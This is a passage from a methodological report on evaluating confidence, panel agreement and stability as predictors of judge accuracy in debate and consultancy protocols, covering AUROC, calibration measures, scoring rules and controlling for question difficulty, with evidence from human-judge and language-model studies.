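Comparing correlations across protocols can mislead because correlation depends on accuracy. In the last column, a proxy that ranks judgments equally well under every protocol has a correlation of 0.31 when accuracy is 75% and about half that when accuracy is 95%. The same happens in real data. *The influence of base rates on correlations* (Babchishin and Helmus, 2015) related 109 yes-or-no items in Canadian offenders' records to officers' overall risk ratings. A prior violent offence, recorded for half of the offenders, had a correlation of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.71. A current homicide offence, recorded for only 7.3%, had a correlation of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.66. Across all the items, the correlation was much smaller when one answer was rare, while AUROC changed little.

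*r* can still be useful because it reflects how little variation there is to predict when almost every judgment is correct. A proxy with an AUROC of 0.70 explains about 9% of the variance in correctness at 75% accuracy, but under 3% at 95%. Even so, AUROC should be the main result of a question-level analysis, since protocols will differ in accuracy and judges will use the scale in different ways. Reporting accuracy and *r* beside it takes only one line and lets readers compare the result with older studies.

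Researchers who have the individual scores should count pairs instead of converting *r*. For the eight judgments, *r* is 0.41, which the formulas convert to 0.75, close to the true 0.73. For the 100 majority verdicts, *r* is 0.30 and the formulas give 0.71, well above the true 0.675, because a score with two levels is far from normally distributed. The conversion is most useful for planning, when there are no scores yet, and for reading papers that report only *r*.

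### The type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists have long used the same measure to study how well people know when they are right. They distinguish the type 1 task, which in a debate is telling the correct answer from the wrong one, from the type 2 task, which is telling one's own correct responses from one's errors. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes how to build a type 2 ROC curve from confidence ratings. Each confidence level serves in turn as a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of correct judgments at or above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong judgments at or above it.

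| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2/5 | 0/3 |
| 0.80 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.65 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | 5/5 | 3/3 |

If you plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and join the points with straight lines, starting from zero, the area under the curve is 0.73, which is the AUROC already found by counting pairs. The same graph works for agreement or stability, although "type 2" strictly refers to a judge's own confidence.

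The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't measure the overall level of confidence. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who is right 60% of the time but reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person's AUROC is a perfect 1, yet they are badly overconfident. AUROC also tends to be higher when the task is easier.

In psychology, the curve usually describes one person who has made hundreds of quick decisions. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition, including the type 2 area. He calculated each measure separately from two halves of each person's data. The average correlation between the halves was 0.86 when he used 100 decisions but only 0.42 when he used 50. Few people will judge 100 debates, so a debate study will normally have to pool decisions from different judges.

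Pooling verdicts from different judges changes what AUROC measures. Suppose one judge is always 90% confident and right in 90 of 100 debates, while another is always 60% confident and right in 60 of 100. Each judge has an AUROC of 0.5, because confidence that never varies can't distinguish a judge's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Together they have an AUROC of 0.70. The pooled figure is useful for deciding whose verdicts to check, but it isn't evidence that judges can spot their own mistakes. Also reporting the average AUROC within judges, even if it is noisy, helps separate that ability from differences between judges.

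### When only part of the curve matters

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but most decisions use just one. Suppose a company has 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and can send 100 to an expert. One possible proxy is stability: when the speaking order is reversed, 100 verdicts flip, and 80 of these are wrong. Another is certainty: judges say they are certain of 300 verdicts, all of which are correct, and give the same lower rating to the other 700. Both proxies have an AUROC of 0.69, but the expert would see 80 wrong verdicts if the company sent the 100 that flipped, and only about 29 if it sent a random 100 of the 700 with the lower rating.

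The expert would find 80 errors by checking the verdicts that flipped, but only about 29 by checking 100 of the 700 uncertain verdicts at random. But if the company wants 300 verdicts to act on without checking them, certainty is much better. Selecting by certainty gives 300 verdicts with no errors, while 300 random verdicts from those that didn't flip would include about 40.

For a fixed budget like this, the study should report the share of errors the expert would catch at that budget, which here is 40% with stability and 14% with certainty. Another option, which McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss in detail, is to report the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. This suits a company that is willing to accept no more than, say, 10% of wrong verdicts.

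A partial area is better when the limit is only roughly known. It is the area under one stretch of the curve, such as false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.1. Dividing it by the width of the stretch gives the average hit rate over that range, which is 0.41 for certainty and 0.08 for stability. A proxy with two levels has only one real cut-off, so the company would have to break ties at random to reach the points between that cut-off and the ends of the curve.

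These narrower measures are noisier than the full AUROC because they depend heavily on the few judgments near the cut-off. They also give researchers more ways to find a flattering result, so researchers should choose the operating point or range based on the decision the proxy will inform, not on the data. The full AUROC is the better default when the proxy's use is not yet known.

### When there are few errors

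A proxy is harder to test when judges are more accurate, because there are fewer wrong judgments to compare with the correct ones. Michael and colleagues' judges made 16 errors per 100 judgments in human debates and 26 in human consultancies, so the same number of judgments provides less evidence about which verdicts to doubt in debate, the more accurate protocol.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of AUROC, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For a true AUROC of 0.70 and normal scores with equal variance, it is approximately

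standard error ≈ 0.26 × √(1/correct + 1/wrong),

where "correct" and "wrong" are the numbers of judgments of each kind. The smaller number dominates the sum. The table applies this to 200 independent judgments.

| Judge accuracy | Wrong judgments | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 75% | 50 | 0.042 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.061 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
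| 95% | 10 | 0.084 | 0.54 to 0.86 |

At 90% accuracy, the 3,600 pairs all draw on the same 20 errors. Adding correct judgments, however many, could not reduce the standard error from 0.061 to below 0.058, whereas adding 20 more errors would reduce it to 0.045. Real judgments often share a question or a judge, which generally makes the estimate less precise than the table shows and raises the number of judgments needed.

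A single unusual error can also move the result. With 10 errors and 190 correct judgments, each error accounts for a tenth of AUROC. If one judge misreads the scale and gives a wrong verdict the highest confidence in the data instead of the lowest, AUROC falls by 0.10. The same slip on a correct judgment changes it by about 0.005. If there are no errors, there are no pairs to compare, and AUROC is undefined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the type 2 area was undefined for this reason in conditions where the models made no mistakes.

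## Check whether the score can be read as a probability

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed share of correct verdicts, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. A score can have a high AUROC without being calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks verdicts. A ranking is enough for choosing which verdicts to check, but a company that wants to act on every verdict with at least a 90% chance of being right also needs calibrated probabilities.

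In this invented example, 200 judgments fall at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The scores rank the verdicts well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but every stated probability is too high. If the company acts on the 150 verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 or more, it would expect 6 errors based on the judges' stated probabilities but get 20.

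The reverse can also happen. A judge who flips a coin for every verdict and always states a confidence of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### The calibration curve and ECE

A calibration curve plots observed accuracy against stated confidence. Perfectly calibrated judgments lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. When judges use many confidence values, researchers group them into bins, such as 0.90 to 1.00, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

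Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average size of the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of judgments in each bin:

ECE = Σ (judgments in bin / all judgments) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30, which equals 0.145. The number alone doesn't show whether judges were too confident or not confident enough, so it should always come with the curve.

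ECE also depends on how the judgments are grouped into bins. Suppose half of the judgments have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 80% of the time. With one bin for each half, ECE is 0.10. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they can make calibrated judges look miscalibrated. If perfectly calibrated judges give 20 verdicts at a confidence of 0.75, they will often get 13 or 17 right instead of 15. On average, their observed accuracy misses 0.75 by about 0.08. ECE ignores the direction of each miss, so misses in different bins don't cancel out. For a bin of *n* judgments with a true accuracy of *p*, the average miss is roughly 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table shows the average ECE this formula gives for perfectly calibrated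 judges whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

| Independent judgments | ECE with 5 bins | ECE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The true value is 0 in every cell. An ECE of 0.07 from 100 judgments is therefore no evidence of poor calibration. Subtracting the figure in the table from an observed ECE would overcorrect, however, because the bias shrinks when the real gaps are large. It is better to simulate. Treat each stated confidence as the true probability, generate random outcomes a thousand times and calculate ECE each time with the same bins. If the observed ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the judges are probably miscalibrated. (This assumes independent judgments.)

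### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score can be calculated without bins. It is the average, over all judgments, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always states 0.50 scores 0.25. In the example, the Brier score is 0.172.

A single Brier score mixes several things, which a standard decomposition separates:

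Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. (Statisticians usually call this term "reliability", even though a higher value is worse.) Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the levels separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is overall accuracy, and doesn't depend on confidence.

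For the 200 judgments, the calculation is 0.033 − 0.036 + 0.174 = 0.172, allowing for rounding. Overall accuracy is 77.5%, so a judge who stated 0.775 every time would have scored 0.174. The judges' confidence contains useful information, but their overconfidence cancels almost all of the benefit. If each confidence level had matched its observed accuracy, the score would have been 0.139.

The decomposition is exact only when all the judgments in a group have the same confidence. With small groups, sampling noise inflates both calibration error and resolution. The overall score doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer figure to report for 100 or 200 judgments.

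### Logistic recalibration

Another way to avoid bins is to fit a line to all of the judgments at once. The log-odds of a probability *c* is log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and logistic recalibration fits

log-odds of being correct = *a* + *b* × log-odds of stated confidence.

Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means confidence is too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a stated 0.99 corresponds to a real probability of 0.91, and a stated 0.60 corresponds to 0.55. A slope of 0 means confidence contains no information about accuracy.

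For the 200 judgments, the slope is 0.92 and the intercept is −1.23. The fitted line converts scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.95, 0.69 and 0.51, close to the observed accuracies. The intercept is hard to interpret when the slope isn't 1, but fitting the line again with the slope fixed at 1 solves this. The intercept is then −1.41, which means the real odds of being right are about a quarter of the stated odds.

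If the 200 judgments are independent, the 95% range for the slope is about 0.6 to 1.2. A study of this size could clearly show that the judges are overconfident, but not whether their confidence is also too spread out.

A confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the researchers must cap it, say at 0.99, and should check that the result doesn't depend on the cap. If judges gave a 0–100 rating instead of a probability, the researchers should use the rating itself in the regression. The fitted line still converts ratings to probabilities, but a slope of 1 no longer has a special meaning.

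### Agreement, stability and Elo need a conversion first

A panel agreement of 0.67 means that two of the three judges chose the verdict, not that the verdict has a 67% chance of being right. In the earlier example of 100 three-judge panels, the majority was right in 60 of the 68 unanimous panels (88%) and in 20 of the 32 split ones (62.5%). It would be wrong to call the unanimous panels overconfident by 12 points, because their agreement of 1.0 was not a prediction that they would always be right.

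Researchers can check the calibration of these proxies only after converting them to probabilities. For a score with a few levels, such as agreement in a small panel or whether a verdict flips, a lookup table is enough, with 0.88 for unanimous panels and 0.625 for split ones. Logistic regression works better for scores with many possible values.

The researchers must then test the conversion on data they did not use to build it. On the same 100 panels, the lookup table has an ECE of exactly 0 because it gives each level its own observed accuracy, and a table built from a useless proxy would too. The researchers should divide the data by question, so that verdicts on the same question don't appear in both parts. If there are too few questions to set some aside for testing, they can divide the questions into five groups, build the conversion on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each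 group has been used for testing. The conversion will still be rough, because with 32 split panels, the 95% range around 62.5% runs from about 45% to 77%.

The Elo formula gives the probability that one debater beats another, which is easy to misread as the probability that the judge is correct. To convert a rating into judge accuracy, researchers have to fit a line across many protocols and test it on protocols they left out of the fit.

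Recalibration that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't fix a proxy that ranks badly. The recalibrated probabilities may also be wrong on a new kind of question, even if the ranking is still good. For example, unanimous panels might be right 88% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on a harder set, yet still be right more often than split panels on both. If the harder set had no answer key, nobody would notice the drop in accuracy.

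### How to ask for confidence

A badly chosen reward can ruin a judge's calibration. Suppose a judge believes that answer A has a 70% chance of being correct. If the reward is the probability given to the correct answer, the judge gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%. If the Brier score is used as a penalty instead, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used.

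A proper scoring rule works only if judges understand it. During training, Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score, which works like the Brier score. Many concluded that the best strategy was to give the maximum confidence every time. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. Michael and colleagues had instead built their scoring rule into the interface, where a bar graph showed judges the score they would get if either answer was correct. They ranked judges on a leaderboard and paid them by the hour regardless of score. A judge who cares only about coming first on a leaderboard may do better by gambling on extreme answers.

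The permitted range also affects whether a score can be read as a probability. Khan and colleagues' judges assigned each answer between 5% and 95%, in steps of five points, and could not choose 50%. Confidence in the chosen answer therefore had nine possible values, from 55% to 95%. The cap prevents infinite log-odds and very large penalties, but judges who are almost certain can report only 95%, so they will look underconfident if they are right 99% of the time. A judge with no idea must report 55%. Excluding 50% is still useful because it gives every judgment a clear verdict. Researchers should report how many answers fall on the limits.

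Letting judges decide when a debate ends can also make them overconfident. Imagine a judge who has an 80% chance of being right after every round, but whose stated confidence varies at random between 0.70 and 0.90. If the debate has a fixed length, the judge's average confidence is 0.80, which matches their accuracy. If the judge stops on first reaching 0.90, every final confidence is 0.90, which is ten points too high. Because the final scores are all the same, they also can't be used to rank debates. A perfectly rational judge would not have this problem, because their confidence would contain no such noise.

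Michael and colleagues let judges choose when to stop. They found that in 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning. They suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. A study of confidence could instead fix the number of rounds, as the other three studies below did. If judges choose when to stop, the researchers should record a probability after every round and also analyse the one given after the opening statements, which every judge provides.

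### Selective accuracy

Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the judgments that remain after researchers drop those below a confidence threshold. Coverage is the share that remains. In the example of 200 judgments, a threshold of 0.99 gives a selective accuracy of 95% at 50% coverage, a threshold of 0.90 gives 87% at 75% coverage, and keeping all the judgments gives 77.5%.

Like AUROC, selective accuracy doesn't require calibration, but a threshold that works in one study or protocol may fail in another. A curve of selective accuracy against coverage is more useful than a single point, and protocols are best compared at equal coverage. Researchers who want to recommend a threshold should choose it on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

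### Evidence from human judges

Four studies have measured the confidence of human judges in debates, with a different design each time.

| Study | How judges gave confidence | Accuracy after debate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Probability for each answer, with a logarithmic score | 84% | ECE of 0.11; 88% correct at a confidence of 95% or more |
| Khan and colleagues | Probability from 5% to 95%, with no score | 88% | 94% correct among the 65% kept at a threshold of 75% |
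| Rahman and colleagues | Verdict and 0–100 rating | 70% | Brier score of 0.231 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Verdict and 0–100 rating | 61% | 75.0% correct among the 27.6% kept at a threshold of 85 |

Using bins ten percentage points wide, Michael and colleagues found that the final probabilities had an ECE of 0.11 in 154 human debates and 0.17 in 96 human consultancies. With this many judgments, perfectly calibrated judges with evenly spread confidences would average an ECE of about 0.06 in the debates and 0.07 in the consultancies, so part of both figures may be noise. Chance could also explain some of the 0.06 difference between debate and consultancy.

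Their calibration curves are more informative. The researchers used the probabilities from every turn of the conversation to get more data in each bin. Judges were overconfident when they gave probabilities between 90% and 100% in every condition, including those with AI debaters. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. AI debate had the lowest ECE when calculated this way, but apparently only because its judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%, where it is easy to be calibrated.

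Overconfidence at the top of the scale lowers scores substantially. Human debate judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, only four points above the average accuracy. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. Human consultancies averaged a lower score, −1.24, even though the judges were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.15 to 0.20 points of that. If the judges had stated 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. Human debate judges averaged −0.89, and they too would have scored better by always stating their average accuracy.

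In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, human judges were underconfident in debates, and better calibrated there than in consultancies. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, dropping every judgment below 75% confidence kept 65% of them and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. These figures imply that the dropped judgments contained about two-thirds of the errors but were still right about 77% of the time, although the judges had given them at most 70% confidence. At every confidence threshold, the judgments kept were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

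When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts, weighting each vote by confidence worked best of the methods they tried and raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Part of that gain comes from having more judges, since a simple majority also beat a single judge. Carro and colleagues found only a small difference between weighted voting (65.3% of groups correct) and simple voting (62.5%).

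Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence before and after each session. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. The similar starting scores are reassuring because the researchers had picked the debate judges from the consultancy judges, partly for their thoughtful engagement. Higher accuracy in debate explains about 0.03 of the final 0.10 gap, since always stating the average accuracy as one's confidence would have scored 0.210 in debate and 0.240 in consultancy. Most of the rest probably comes from confident mistakes in consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points in consultancy and 9.9 in debate.

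The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four are worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always stating 50%. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they gave ratings above 80, but the rating scale may also have worsened the scores. The Brier scores appear to treat a rating of 30 as a 30% chance of being right, while someone who picks one of two answers with little confidence probably means something closer to 50%. Before the debates, 30 judgments had ratings of 40 or less, and the rates at which judges later changed their minds imply that 17 of the 30 were correct, so these judges were unsure rather than expecting to be wrong.

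Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from people who worked alone with judgments that group members made before their discussion. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% for judgments with a confidence rating of at least 75, and 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgments rated at least 85. The reported percentages fit a pool of roughly 220 judgments, so about 60 would have met the higher threshold, and the 95% range for their accuracy would be about 64% to 86%. A rating of 85 or more was therefore informative, but it didn't mean an 85% chance of being right. In consultancy, confidence rose without any improvement in accuracy. Judges who were less confident before a debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more accuracy from it than the others did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

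These studies should not be ranked by their results, because ECE, the Brier score and selective accuracy measure different things and can't be converted into one another. Even the two selective accuracies are not comparable, because Khan and colleagues started from 88% and kept two-thirds of the judgments, while Carro and colleagues started from 61% and kept about a quarter. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after every debate, so they could correct their overconfidence, whereas Khan and colleagues stopped giving such feedback after training. The questions also differed. Two of the studies used fiction that the judges had not read, and the other two used factual claims on which many judges already had an opinion.

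The comparisons within each study are more trustworthy. Three of the four studies, each using a different scale, found better calibration in debate than in consultancy, and the fourth found that consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that an opponent makes judges' confidence more realistic. We have much less evidence about how far to trust a particular confidence level, since judges who reported confidence above 90% were overconfident in one study and judges in another were underconfident overall. A new study should therefore estimate its own conversion from confidence to probability, and publish the confidence and correctness of every judgment so others can calculate the measures they need.

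## Separate the proxy's information from question difficulty

Judges tend to be both more confident and more accurate on easy questions. Confidence that only separates easy questions from hard ones can therefore have a high AUROC and even be well calibrated. A company could use such a proxy to find the questions its judges are more likely to get wrong, but not to decide which judge to believe when two disagree about the same question.

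Question difficulty is how likely a given kind of judge is to get a question wrong under a stated condition, so it depends on the judge and the condition as well as the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures it as the share of language models in a reference group that answer incorrectly, and a different group could give a different figure. A question about a short story might be easy for someone who has read the story, a pure guess for someone who hasn't, and somewhere in between for a judge who has watched a debate about it.

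### Split the pairs by question

Suppose ten judges decide an easy question and ten decide a hard one. Every judgment on the easy question has a proxy score of 1, and nine of the ten are correct. Every judgment on the hard question has a score of 0, and one of the ten is correct. These numbers come from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to a language model's answers. Pairing each of the ten correct judgments with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs.

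| Correct judgment | Wrong judgment | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The 100 pairs earn 90 points, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. The 82 between-question pairs earn 81 of those points, so the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99. The score never varies within a question, so the 18 within-question pairs are all ties and earn 9 points, which makes the within-question AUROC 0.5. The score therefore can't be used to choose which of the ten judges to believe on a given question.

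The same split works for any data set. AUROC is the number of points divided by the number of pairs. If *n*₁ pairs from the same question earn *s*₁ points, and *n*₂ pairs from different questions earn *s*₂ points, then

pooled AUROC = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

Since *s*₁ is *n*₁ times the within-question AUROC, and *s*₂ is *n*₂ times the between-question AUROC, this becomes

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

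where λ = *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.9.

If a study has *Q* questions and the same number of judgments on each, λ can't exceed 1/*Q*, so with 100 questions it is at most 1%. The pooled AUROC then barely measures how well a proxy separates right judges from wrong ones on the same question. Suppose one proxy has a within-question AUROC of 0.70 and a between-question AUROC of 0.60, and another has 0.50 and 0.75. With λ at 1%, their pooled AUROCs are 0.60 and 0.75, so the second looks much better even though it does no better than chance within a question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives a similar warning about pooling parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty, and relates the problem to Simpson's paradox.

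If each question has only one judgment, there are no same-question pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC. An AUROC of 0.75 could then mean that judges sensed when they were being misled, or only that they noticed some questions were hard. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more questions in the same way would not help distinguish them.

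### Evidence from language models

The clearest tests so far come from language models, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored 192,315 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each answer's score was the share of the model's *other* answers to that problem that were correct, so it used nothing from the answer itself. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. This crude measure of difficulty still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873. Studies that predict correctness from a model's internal activity have reported values between 0.79 and 0.95, so difficulty alone could produce results of that size.

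Bulut then reconstructed one of these published results, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. A simple classifier predicted whether each answer would be correct from the model's internal state after the answer's first four tokens (words or parts of words). Its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with a good mix of correct and wrong answers, its within-question AUROC was 0.496 (95% range 0.466 to 0.527), about what chance would give. The classifier's predictions therefore reflected how hard each problem was, without identifying which attempts at it would fail.

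Some questions can have a high AUROC even when the average is near 0.5. Bulut trained a separate classifier for each of the 22 problems, and three of the classifiers had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. Wrong answers were rare on these three problems, and on two of them the wrong answers were also much shorter than the correct ones. A debate study should therefore check how much within-question results vary across questions, although five or ten judges per question will reveal only large differences.

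Zhou and colleagues found a weak signal within questions. They tested five models on three sets of mathematics and science questions and measured certainty from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. For one of their four measures, AUROC was 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

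Stated confidence held up better in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on nine benchmarks. The paper measured each question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other three solved it, then compared only answers to questions with the same difficulty score. The average AUROC fell only from 0.765 to 0.74. It fell more on olympiad problems (from 0.845 to 0.746) and did not fall on a broad test of academic knowledge.

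These findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues asked for confidence after the model had finished its answer, while Bulut's classifier used only the first few words. Zhang and colleagues also controlled for difficulty more loosely. Questions that the same number of other models solved may still differ in difficulty for the model being tested, a problem that comparing answers to the same question avoids. The 0.74 is good evidence that stated confidence contains information beyond the difficulty that other models share, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question.

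Training can also raise pooled AUROC without improving how well the signal separates successes from failures on the same task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model to state how likely it was to complete tasks in a text-based game. For the first three steps of each attempt, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the training method. AUROC among attempts at the same task showed no detectable improvement, but each of those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a moderate gain.

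Hathidara also identified how far an attempt has progressed as a confounder, which could matter in debates. In two of three game environments, a score based only on step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. In a debate where judges decide when to stop, the number of rounds could be a similar confounder. Researchers who pool ratings from every turn, as Michael and colleagues did for their calibration curves, should compare ratings from the same round when calculating AUROC.

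### Easier tasks raise AUROC itself

Difficulty causes a second problem, which would remain even if every question were equally hard. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) explains that people guess more often on hard tasks, and even someone with perfect self-knowledge can't tell which guesses will turn out to be right. Suppose a judge is always right and reports 90% confidence in debates where the judge knows the answer, but guesses and reports 50% in the others. If the judge guesses in 20% of debates, accuracy is 90% and AUROC is 0.94. If the judge guesses in 60%, accuracy is 70% and AUROC is 0.79, even though the judge's self-knowledge is equally good.

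Rahnev measured this effect in three data sets in which people made simple visual decisions at different levels of difficulty. In all three, the type 2 AUROC was higher on the easier decisions, by an average of 2.29 standard deviations. The four other standard measures he tested without a correction, including the correlation between confidence and accuracy, also rose strongly.

One remedy is to divide a person's AUROC by the value that a standard model of decision-making predicts from their performance. Rahnev found that this overcorrected, leaving a difference of 0.39 standard deviations in the opposite direction. M-ratio, a related ratio of how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong decisions to how well they do the task, left a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations. Subtracting the predicted value worked less well than dividing by it. But these corrections need more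 decisions per person than a debate study is likely to have. Rahnev also recommends using a single level of difficulty where possible.

A higher AUROC in debate than in consultancy is therefore weak evidence that debate improves judges' self-knowledge, because debate usually produces higher accuracy too. The comparison is more informative on a subset of questions where the two protocols have similar accuracy, provided that the researchers choose the subset using other judges' results.

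### Collect several judgments on each question

The most direct way to remove the effect of question difficulty is to have several judges decide each question and calculate AUROC only from pairs of judgments on the same question. The judgments in a pair should also come from the same protocol. Otherwise, a proxy could score well just because judges are more confident and more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

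In the invented data set at the start of the report, the correct debate judgments on question 1 had confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, and the wrong one had 0.60. On question 2, the correct judgments had 0.65 and 0.75, and the wrong one had 0.70. Pairing each correct judgment with the wrong one on the same question gives two pairs per question. The correct judgment has the higher confidence in both pairs on question 1 and in one pair on question 2, so the within-question AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75, compared with 0.88 for the pooled data. The consultancies supply no pairs, because all three judges were right on question 1 and all three were wrong on question 2.

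That loss of data is the method's main drawback. If each of five judges independently has an 85% chance of being right, all five will agree on 44% of questions. If the chance is 95% on half of the questions and 75% on the rest, they will agree on 51%. Questions on which all five agree contribute nothing to the estimate, so the sample-size calculation has to include the number of judges per question.

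Within-question AUROC describes only questions on which judges disagree, and the questions it leaves out may be the most important ones. If a dishonest debater persuades all five judges to confidently choose the wrong answer, the AUROC doesn't change. Researchers should therefore report how many questions had unanimous wrong verdicts and how confident the judges were about them.

A question on which five judges split 3–2 supplies six pairs, while a 4–1 split supplies four. The λ formula requires this weighting by pairs. Researchers can instead calculate AUROC for each contested question and average the results, which stops a few evenly split questions from dominating. For the certainty measure above, Zhou and colleagues obtained 0.583 when weighting by pairs and 0.615 when averaging across questions. Either method is defensible, but researchers should choose one before they see the data.

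If all five judges read the same debate, the comparison holds constant both the question and how well the debate went, so it tests only whether the more confident judges are more often right. To also test whether low confidence indicates a bad debate, researchers need to run two or more debates on at least some of the questions and compare judgments on the same question after different debates.

### How panel agreement behaves within a question

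A panel's overall level of agreement is the same for all its members, so the within-question AUROC of this score is always 0.5. The score can still compare questions, so this result isn't evidence against agreement as a proxy.

Scoring each judge by the share of the *other* judges who agree solves this. But with an odd number of judges and two possible answers, everyone in the majority scores higher than everyone in the minority, so all the pairs from a question earn full points if the majority is right and no points if it is wrong.

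Suppose 20 panels of five are split. The majority is right in ten 4–1 splits and six 3–2 splits, and wrong in one 4–1 split and three 3–2 splits. The right majorities supply 10 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 76 pairs and the wrong ones supply 1 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 22, so the within-question AUROC is 76/98, or 0.78. If each question has equal weight, it is 16/20, or 0.80, which is the majority's accuracy on contested questions, and researchers should describe it that way. Testing whether *more* agreement means a more reliable verdict requires comparing different questions and controlling for their difficulty.

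### Measure difficulty without the debate

Scores that describe a whole question, such as agreement and stability, need a separate measure of difficulty. So does any study with only one judgment per question. The best measure comes from a separate group of judges who answer the same questions without seeing a debate. Each question's difficulty score is the share of these judges who get it wrong.

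The judges used to estimate a question's difficulty must be separate from the panel being tested, because using the panel's own answers would create an artefact. Suppose four of five judges are right. Each correct judge has three correct colleagues out of four, while the incorrect judge has four, so the question looks easier for the judge who got it wrong. Bulut notes that for this reason the difficulty score based on a model's other answers has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0, even though it did well between questions.

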